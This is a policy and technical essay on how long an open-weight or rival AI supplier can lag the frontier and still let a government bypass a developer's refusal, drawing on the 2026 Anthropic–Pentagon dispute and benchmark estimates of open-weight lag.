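# How far behind the frontier a willing AI supplier can lag and still defeat others' refusal

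## What would it mean for one willing supplier to defeat the others' refusal?

Governments use AI models for translation, intelligence analysis, planning, cyber operations and much else, and they get the best models from a few private companies. A company can refuse to supply its model for a particular purpose through its terms for all customers, through a contract with one agency, or by withdrawing the model. The effect of a refusal depends on whether the government can find a willing supplier. A willing supplier is any source of a model that will serve the refused use, whether a rival company or a downloaded model that the government runs itself.

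The willing supplier may have a weaker model than the companies that refuse. Its lag is the time between the first frontier model reaching some level of ability and the supplier's model reaching the same level. How long the lag can be before the government loses something it wants depends as much on the task as on the models.

The problem became a practical one in early 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, would not let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful" uses. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and within hours Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, as Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* recounts. The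 dispute then went to court, where Anthropic lost 2-1 on appeal and asked for a rehearing, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), says a new model has a few months of broad availability before it becomes "sub-frontier" and has to compete on price. A model keeps its capabilities after it drops off the frontier. Developers also keep new models to themselves for a while, so the public frontier, which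 excludes unreleased models, can be below the best that exists.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set by training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access only through an application, a programming interface or a licensed host, so it can restrict or end the service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Publication is irreversible because copies survive on other people's machines even if a hosting site deletes the files (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Some developers attach licence conditions to their weights, but a developer who objects to what a government does with a downloaded copy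 cannot disable it. The government does have to supply the hardware and staff to run the model.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks in early 2026. They warn that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful a model will be in practice. Scores are too high when test questions have leaked into the training data, and the same model can excel at a hard task and fail a simpler one. A model's lag on the work an intelligence agency wants done may therefore be longer or shorter than its lag on benchmarks.

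### How a developer restricts a government

Most restrictions start from a usage policy, the developer's list of what customers may and may not do with a model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Anthropic's original contract with the Pentagon, from the summer of 2025, held the department to the same policy as everyone else. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace the policy with "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not go that far, and asked for a guarantee on its two exceptions. It later described these as concerning "high-level usage areas", with operational decisions left to the military. So Anthropic was refusing categories of work, and did not claim a veto over particular missions. But Axios's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that a senior official complained of a considerable gray area around both exceptions,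 and said that the Pentagon could not work by negotiating individual cases with a supplier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to surveillance on the basis of democratic values, arguing that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. His objection to weapons was mainly about reliability. He wrote that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to run a weapon without a human, but left open the possibility that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. If Amodei is right about reliability, a willing supplier with an older general-purpose model has a worse product to offer for weapons than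 the one Anthropic withheld. The same does not follow for surveillance, because his objection there assumes that the technology works.

A developer can also build restrictions into the service. It can train the model to decline certain requests, monitor use, limit where the model runs, or place its own engineers alongside the customer. OpenAI promised such measures, and Windows On Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) argued that the true test of the OpenAI agreement was these safeguards and monitoring rather than the contract language. The newsletter Understanding AI was doubtful about them, because an agency running mass surveillance would naturally split the work among many copies of a model, and any single copy might lack the context to detect the purpose.

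Suppliers can be willing to different degrees. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same two uses that Anthropic had refused, but Understanding AI read the published wording and concluded that it did not meaningfully restrict either one. The surveillance clause forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but defines the limit by laws already in place when the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. If that reading is right, a company can announce that it refuses a use and still be the willing supplier for it.

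### Three results that all go by the name of defeat

When people say that another supplier has defeated a refusal, they may have any of these in mind:

- The government can do the task at all. Some model that it can get hold of produces usable results.
- The government can do the task as well as before, with no more errors, staff or money than the refused model would have needed.
- The government can do the task as soon as it wished, before the occasion for it has passed.

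Translating intercepted messages shows how these can differ. Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read. A guest on Ezra Klein's show, in an interview that New Savanna (2026) reposted, recalled one agency estimating that it needed eight million analysts. The guest had forgotten which agency, so the figure indicates little more than the scale of the problem. Suppose an agency uses a closed frontier model to translate messages in a language that few of its officers know. The developer withdraws the model, and the agency installs an open-weight model that is a year behind.

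The refusal has failed in the first sense, because translation continues. The older model translates most messages well enough for an officer to see what they are about, and an agency that previously had no machine translation would be delighted with it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of each day's messages matter, and that the withdrawn model garbled 20 of them while the replacement garbles 100. The agency loses 80 more important messages every day, and they are unlikely to be a random 80. A weaker model would tend to make mistakes on slang, dialect, code words and half-finished sentences, all of which are common in messages between people with something to hide. The extra errors hardly matter if the agency is sorting traffic by subject, but they may matter a great deal if it is acting on one message that gives a time and a place. The agency could have human linguists check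 the doubtful cases and recover most of the lost accuracy, but it would then be paying salaries for work the withdrawn model did by itself. The willing supplier has therefore defeated the refusal in the first sense but not in the second.

A replacement model can be as good as the old one and still arrive too late. Officials have to clear it for secret material, install it, and adapt it to the agency's other software. If this takes four months and the operation that needed the translations lasts three, the willing supplier has not defeated the refusal for that operation. The guest on Klein's show said that some of this analysis has to happen in real time during military operations. An accurate but slow model would fail there too.

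The meaning of "as well as before" also depends on the baseline. A supplier with a steady lag of twelve months will match the model that the agency lost twelve months after that model first appeared, so the shortfall against this fixed baseline is temporary. The shortfall against the refusing companies' latest models never closes, because those models keep improving as well. The fixed baseline suits a task like translation, where the messages don't get harder just because models improve. The moving baseline suits contests in which an opponent has the newest models.

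Remarks from the 2026 dispute fall under all three headings, though the speakers seldom said which they meant. Platformer's reporting bears on whether another supplier could do the task at all. It said the administration was already using AI for the kind of domestic monitoring that Anthropic refused, and cited a lawsuit in which three labor unions made the still unproven allegation that two federal departments had used AI tools for mass surveillance. Astral Codex Ten relayed a report that bears on whether another supplier could do the task as well. According to that report, the Pentagon already had Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on its classified systems but wanted something more cutting-edge. On timing, the official who spoke to Axios conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government applications.

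### Two opposed claims

One view is that a supplier a year behind the frontier is enough for nearly everything that a government would be refused. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of this argument in *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). In his scenario, the leading companies' models can enable mass surveillance by 2027, but those companies all refuse to sell them for it. Patel expects that by 2028 at the latest, open models will match what the frontier could do twelve months earlier. The government would then use an open model, which "might not be the smartest thing in the world" but could follow a camera feed.

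*Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on the blog Schneier on Security, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. They describe the top models as nearly interchangeable, with users preferring the best one to the tenth best only about six times in ten. They add that the Pentagon has already deployed dozens of open-weight models and would have options even if no big technology company would sell to it.

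Patel's argument depends on the lag really being about a year and on the refused work being easy enough for a year-old model. The second condition is plausible for watching camera feeds, and Understanding AI likewise judged open-weight models already good enough for many surveillance activities. But the camera example doesn't show that a year-old model could do nearly everything a government might be refused. The preference figure is also weaker support than it looks, because when a request is easy, both models answer it well and users choose between them almost at random. Two models could therefore be nearly tied on everyday requests and still differ widely on the hardest ones.

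The opposing view is that the newest models matter enough for refusal by the leading companies to constrain a government. There is some evidence for this in the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for compelling companies to serve national defense, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. Amodei observed that such a threat implies Claude is essential to national security, and the Pentagon had little reason to make it if it thought last year's models would do just as well. But Astral Codex Ten had heard that Claude was the only leading model connected to the classified systems and that connecting another would be a nuisance, and suspected that wounded pride was also a motive. If so, the threats came from anger and the time needed to switch, and are weak evidence of how much the newest capabilities were worth. The official's "just behind" is similarly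 ambiguous, since a rival can be behind in adapting its model to government work while its underlying model is equally capable.

The 2026 dispute is a poor test of either claim. One frontier developer refused and another signed within hours, so the willing supplier had almost no lag. Lag starts to matter only when all frontier developers refuse the same use and the government has to turn to a developer behind them. In that situation, it would count against the first claim if governments badly wanted some refused task that year-old models could not do. The second claim would be in doubt if governments used such models and lost no quality or time that they cared about.

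## How much lag can a task tolerate?

When every frontier developer refuses the same use, a government has to wait until a willing supplier's model is good enough. The standard that the model has to reach is the task threshold, the lowest capability at which a model does the task well enough for the government that wants it done. Say that a frontier model first met the threshold *a* months ago, and that the willing supplier lags the frontier by *L* months. The supplier will meet the threshold *L* − *a* months from now, unless *a* is the larger number, in which case it already has. Refusal therefore withholds the capability for

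max(0, *L* − *a*) months.

The tolerable lag, meaning the longest lag at which a willing supplier can already do the task, is just *a*. (The formula assumes that some frontier model can do the task today. If none can, the government would be waiting anyway, and refusal adds the full *L* months once one can.)

The government also needs some switching time, *s*, to clear, install and adapt the replacement. Sometimes officials can do all of this work while they wait, for instance by building around the supplier's current model and swapping in the better one when it arrives. The total delay is then the larger of the wait and *s*. If they can't start until the better model exists, the total delay is the wait plus *s*. Most real cases probably fall in between.

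Suppose the willing supplier is six months behind the frontier and switching to it takes three months. Six months is a realistic lag, since *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put two recent open-weight models 93 and 177 days behind the best closed ones. If a frontier model could first do the task 18 months ago, the supplier caught up a year ago, so refusal delays the government only by the three months of switching, or not at all if the replacement is already running. If a frontier model could first do the task one month ago, the government waits five months for the supplier to catch up, and five to eight months in total, including switching. Halving the supplier's lag would make no difference to the older task, but it would cut the wait for the newer one from five months to two.

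### Thresholds that move

These calculations assume a fixed threshold, which is roughly right for transcribing phone calls and for translation. Each month that passes adds a month to *a*, so if the tolerable lag is 18 months today, it will be 30 months in a year. A supplier with a steady lag will therefore eventually reach the threshold and stay above it.

Attacking a defended network is different because the defenders improve too. For *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted vulnerabilities in real software and asked AI agents to find and repair them without any hint of where they were. The best agent repaired 67% of the test programs at the first attempt, and one that cost four cents a run repaired 58%. Defenders can therefore harden their software cheaply, and they can do it again with each new model.

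Suppose frontier models gain *g* points of capability a month and defenders raise the threshold by *h* points a month. The tolerable lag then grows by 1 − *h*/*g* months each month. In the phone-call case, *h* is zero. If defenders keep pace with the frontier, *h* equals *g* and the tolerable lag doesn't grow. An attacker who needs a model less than four months old today will still need one less than four months old next year, and a supplier that stays six months behind will still be two months short. Defenders who neglect their systems raise the threshold more slowly, so an old model may be enough against a badly run network.

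In some tasks, nearly all the value goes to whoever is first. An unknown flaw in widely used software is worth most to the first person to find it, because the software's maker would repair it and a rival intelligence service might use it. When frontier developers refuse to serve one government, everybody else can still search with frontier models. If others find half of the remaining flaws of some type every three months (an invented rate), a government with a model six months behind starts its search when only a quarter are left. The next frontier model then exposes harder flaws, and others again start searching for them first, so the tolerable lag doesn't grow over time. It is close to zero, though not exactly zero, because searching involves luck and a government with a weaker model may look where nobody else has.

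### What a capability gap does to the success rate

While the government waits, it can use a weaker model that fails more often. How much more often? Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed for exams, gives a way to estimate this. It assigns an ability to each test-taker and a difficulty to each question, and works out both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, applies the simplest version to AI models:

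probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model's odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(ability − difficulty). A given gap in ability between two models therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On the scale in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 400-point gap multiplies the odds by ten.

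CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of succeeding at a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, its odds are 99 to 1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's are about 7 to 1, a success rate of about 88%. Similarly, 90% becomes about 39%, and 50% becomes about 7%. The easiest of these tasks loses the fewest percentage points, but its failures still rise about twelvefold, from one in 100 to one in eight. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio of odds could be from about 11 to 18.

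A single ability score doesn't show how sharply success falls off as a task gets too hard for a model. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a version with a second parameter for this. Where success falls off sharply, a 460-point gap could turn near-certain success into near-certain failure, but where it falls off gradually, the same gap might hardly matter. A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which ranks models on a similar scale, acknowledges that one number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities. CAISI now estimates cyber ability separately, and it found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than overall.

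CAISI's raw results are uneven too. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of hard hacking challenges and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%, but on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 96% and 90%. GPT-5.5's odds of success were thus about 5 times DeepSeek's on the hacking challenges and 2.7 times on the science questions, both well short of 14. This is partly because a benchmark includes some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that neither can, which shrink the average difference between them. An agency's workload is likely to be mixed in the same way, so the factor of 14 is a guide to a single task of known difficulty and probably overstates the loss across a whole day's work.

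### Long chains of steps

Breaking into a network can take dozens of steps, most of which depend on the ones before. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ends the attempt, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. A gap that looks tolerable on one step can therefore make success on the whole chain rare. Over 32 steps, the chance of success is 72% at 99% per step, but about 1.4% at DeepSeek V4 Pro's 88%.

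Compounding also helps a weaker model as it improves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) showed that once a model is accurate on single steps, small further gains in accuracy greatly lengthen the tasks it can finish. If the steps are so easy that GPT-5.5 succeeds at 99.9% of them, the same 460-point gap means DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds at 98.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro would then complete 64% of chains, compared with 97% for GPT-5.5.

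In a 32-step test run by the British and American government institutes, AI agents attacked a simulated corporate network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, success rates of 93% per step for Kimi K3 and nearly 99% for the closed models would give roughly those results. But ten attempts is a small sample, and the steps are not really equal or independent. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), they form nine milestones, and an agent can process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run, which leaves a lot of room to try something else when a step fails.

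Sinha and colleagues note that the chain formula assumes a model's accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Their experiment contradicted the first assumption. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns and gave them both the numbers and the plan. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. This happened with larger models too, but not with models that reasoned at length before answering. The formula can therefore overestimate how well models that don't reason first will do on long tasks.

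The formula can underestimate success because it assumes that errors are never corrected. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the last. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, which would imply success on 36% of chains. They actually completed 51%, because they sometimes repaired earlier damage. Only 39% of chains had no failure at any point, which is close to the formula's result. But a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code, so the steps were far from independent.

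### Letting the weaker model try again

A government with a weaker model can run it more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Here is what ten attempts would do for DeepSeek V4 Pro, assuming the 460-point gap and a reliable way to recognize a success:

| Task | GPT-5.5, one attempt | DeepSeek V4 Pro, one attempt | DeepSeek V4 Pro, ten attempts |
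|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Moderate | 90% | 39% | 99% |
| Hard | 50% | 7% | 50% |
| Chain of 32 easy steps | 72% | 1.4% | 13% |

On the hard task, ten attempts by the weaker model have about the same chance of success as one by the stronger model. The chain remains difficult because each attempt has to start from the beginning. If somebody can check each step before the next one starts, three attempts at each step would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 1.4% to 94%, well above GPT-5.5's rate with one attempt per step. This comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, because GPT-5.5 could also retry steps.

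Real attempts are not independent. A model with a 7% success rate might have a 7% chance at every task, so that retrying helps a lot, or it might always solve seven tasks in a hundred and never solve the rest, so that retrying is useless. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that, for a given average success rate, such hidden differences between tasks lower the chance of at least one success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found signs of these differences in data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. When a model attempted the same task several times, the results were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by a simple statistical model with independent attempts.

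*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction for attempts whose results are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, *k* attempts are worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For illustration, a correlation of 0.5 would make ten attempts worth about 1.8 independent ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of succeeding at the hard task would then rise from 7% with one attempt to about 12% with ten, well below 50%.

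Measured gains from repeated attempts are smaller than the simple formula predicts, but large enough to matter. In software-repair tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 57.6% of tasks with one attempt and 73.6% with four. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts 97% with four. DeepSeek's four attempts still beat a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, which succeeded on 67.1% of tasks, and cost about $0.16 in total, compared with $1.85. When both models had four attempts, Opus 5.5 led with 79.2%. Cuadron and Gupta found a similar result on their programming chains, where Kimi K3 with eight attempts (68%) roughly matched Opus 5.5 with one (67%).

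All of these figures count a task as solved if any attempt passed the researchers' hidden tests, but a government would need its own test. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed that many attempts by a weak model can beat one attempt by a strong model, but only if something can pick out the right answers. This is easy for some tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that running an exploit can prove that it works, whereas a repair that blocks one attack may leave others open. There is no such proof for a translation or an assessment of somebody's intentions. The government can't count on the model to check its own work either. When Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether a piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time.

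*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains why more attempts can't make up for a check that passes some wrong answers. Suppose a check passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If a model is right 7% of the time, only about 43% of the answers that pass will be right, however many times the model tries.

Retries therefore help a willing supplier most in hacking, the area where DeepSeek V4 Pro was furthest behind, as measured by CAISI's challenges. But a failed attempt on a live network can alert its defenders. The simulated network that UK AISI and CAISI used had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it made retrying look less risky than it would be in a real attack.

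### How many errors will the government accept?

The government partly chooses the success rate it requires. Going from 90% success to 99% multiplies a model's odds of success by 11, from 9:1 to 99:1. That takes about 417 points on CAISI's scale, nearly the whole gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about equal to a model released eight months earlier, which suggests that the frontier was gaining about 58 points a month. At that pace, requiring 99% instead of 90% shortens the tolerable lag by about seven months. If a frontier model first reached 90% a year ago, a supplier six months behind is already good enough for a government that accepts 90%, but a government that requires 99% would have to wait another month.

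How accurate a government needs a model to be depends on who bears the consequences of its mistakes. An agency that has to defend each accusation in court will want very few false ones, while an agency that can question the wrong people without consequences may accept a model that is often wrong, and so can use a much older one. The same refusal may therefore hinder a careful government more than a careless one, which most people who favor refusing would not want. A careful government can make up some of the difference by paying people to check the output, as in the translation example.

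High reliability is especially hard to achieve on long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treated an AI agent as having a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. On that assumption, a buyer who wants 80% success instead of 50% has to settle for tasks about a third as long. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had proposed the constant risk, later accepted an analysis in which the risk instead falls as a task proceeds (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). He also noted that two curves fit the data about equally well but give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability.

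The risk may not fall at all. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success rates across tasks of different lengths can't establish that it does. If some tasks suit a model better than others, the risk will appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and for five frontier models in an earlier METR dataset they pointed against a falling risk. That result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and it was less clear in a later dataset.

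A government that needs 99% reliability therefore can't rely on a published curve and would have to test the replacement model on its own work. It would need about 300 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the model succeeds at least 99% of the time. That is manageable for a task that takes minutes, but testing could add a lot to the switching time if the task takes days or the government can't rehearse it safely.

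## How far behind are open-weight models?

A government with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model. Even if every other supplier refuses, the government's lag is therefore no longer than that of the best open-weight model it is willing to run. This makes the lag of open-weight models the most useful general value for *L* in the formulas above. Several groups have measured it.

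Estimates in 2026 ranged from no lag to about ten months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's May finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so commentators tend to treat the gap between open-weight and frontier models as the gap between China and America. Kimi K3 was stronger than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the two articles also relied on different kinds of evidence. CAISI had combined nine tests, two of which it considered uncontaminated by training data. Axios cited rankings by the evaluator Arena, in which Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 at coding the visible parts of websites.

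### Estimates from broad indexes

Raschka's method is the simplest. He takes the day an open-weight model's weights became public and counts back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Several earlier flagships were also two to six months behind when their weights came out, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) and Kimi K3 (95 days).

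Raschka treats the scores as exact, but the research group Epoch AI allows for error in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It measures the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model and finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points on the index. Its update for January to May 2026 found a lag of four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11).

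"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark data, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of them. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the estimated lag rose from four months to six. The choice of standard matters this much because single scores are uncertain. The interval for Kimi K2.6, one of the leading open-weight models that spring, ran from about 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap being measured. The gap in points also looks larger than four months, since Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A government that needs a model to reach a fixed threshold should prefer the stricter six-month figure, since it needs more than a chance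 that the model can do the task.

In 2024 the same group estimated a lag of about a year, but that figure is now out of date. The three-month average also covers that period, so the two figures must differ partly because of method. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That comparison includes closed Chinese models and leaves out American open-weight ones such as Llama, so it doesn't measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier.

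Another approach uses the length of the tasks that models can finish. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that it completes half the time. In Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), a fit to METR's data puts the horizon of closed models at 1.74 times that of open ones. The closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is

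log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, calls the calculation a simplified reproduction. In it, the open models' horizon also doubles faster than the closed models', every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, but that is more a reason to distrust the trends than to expect it to happen.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) chose a new set of tests for each era of AI models and measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model. For reasoning models it took 8.5 months. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They concluded that the time halves with each era. But the first closed model of an era is easier to match than the best one available when the open-weight model arrives.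 Their composite score put Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work, which they attributed partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the frontier, and probably six.

### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

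CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is the longest of the well-known estimates. On CAISI's tests, the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own results as putting the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the model as roughly three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, a larger gap than that interpretation suggests.

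CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, two months later and found it about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Cloutier and colleagues used different tests and also found a six-month lag between the two models. CAISI's estimate is two months shorter than its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that may not mean open-weight models gained on the frontier. The two lags aren't strictly comparable because CAISI's tests for GLM-5.2 no longer included abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

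These are the scores from the two evaluations, in percent:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) | 39 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
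| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 98 |

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that nearly all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's deficit comes from the first three tests, and that each is questionable. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on DeepSeek V4 Pro and extrapolated the rest. PortBench is CAISI's own test, and outsiders can't inspect it. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 using a different method from the public leaderboard's.

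The table supports their main point. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, which is only 11 weeks older, on four of the other six tests and came within five points of it on the remaining two. If CAISI had used only those six, it would probably have reported a lag of two or three months.

But four of those six tests are so easy for current models that every score in the table is 87% or higher, and a test like that can't show much of a gap even if there is one. The particular complaints also look weaker after the later evaluation. CAISI ran the hacking test on GLM-5.2 without extrapolating, and it still scored 39% to GPT-5.5's 71%. The unusual scoring of ARC-AGI-2 applied to every model in the comparison. And CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance, which matters because an American government agency could be suspected of picking tests that favor American companies.

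Brand and Lambert's objection to how CAISI ran the models is stronger. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software and a fixed budget of tokens so that the results would be comparable. Brand and Lambert would test each model with the software it was trained to use and with prompts written for it. They point out that translating a program into another programming language can seem beyond current models in simple setups, although developers had already moved the Bun project from Zig to Rust with a million lines of changes. A government would surely use the best setup it could find. It is unclear whether this would shorten the lag, since closed models would improve too, and Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

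A statistical concern also applies equally to Epoch AI's index and CAISI's. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers than human exams, and that the test-takers' abilities may be clustered. CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models. The 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek V4 Pro's score doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of tests, which evidently matters more.

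### Public tests, private tests and hosting

In 2026, open models were reaching the scores of closed models four to six months late on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months late on eight private ones. One possible explanation is that developers can train for a public test, by practicing on similar tasks if not on the questions themselves. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American developers do, because they want to appear close behind. He names ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, as benchmarks where open models are very far behind. But he considers the models genuinely strong and thinks it would be naive to attribute their scores to overfitting.

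DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on CAISI's private software test than on its public one. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both (81% public, 78% private), while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 74% to 44% and GLM-5.2 from 75% to 42%. Training for the public test could explain these drops, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, also fell, from 73% to 41%. Either OpenAI trained its small model for the public test as well, or the public test doesn't separate weaker models from stronger ones. Whatever the cause, the private results are probably the better guide for a government, because its own work is unlikely to resemble a public benchmark.

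Developers' own announcements, which tend to rely on public tests, give the shortest lags. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 74.2% on a software-engineering test, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, which amounts to no lag. Even for a single ability, the choice of test can reverse the result. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro outdid Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with texts of a million tokens. But Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and V4 Pro 41% on a test of finding several facts hidden in a text of that length. For an agency searching through seized documents, that difference would matter more than either model's average.

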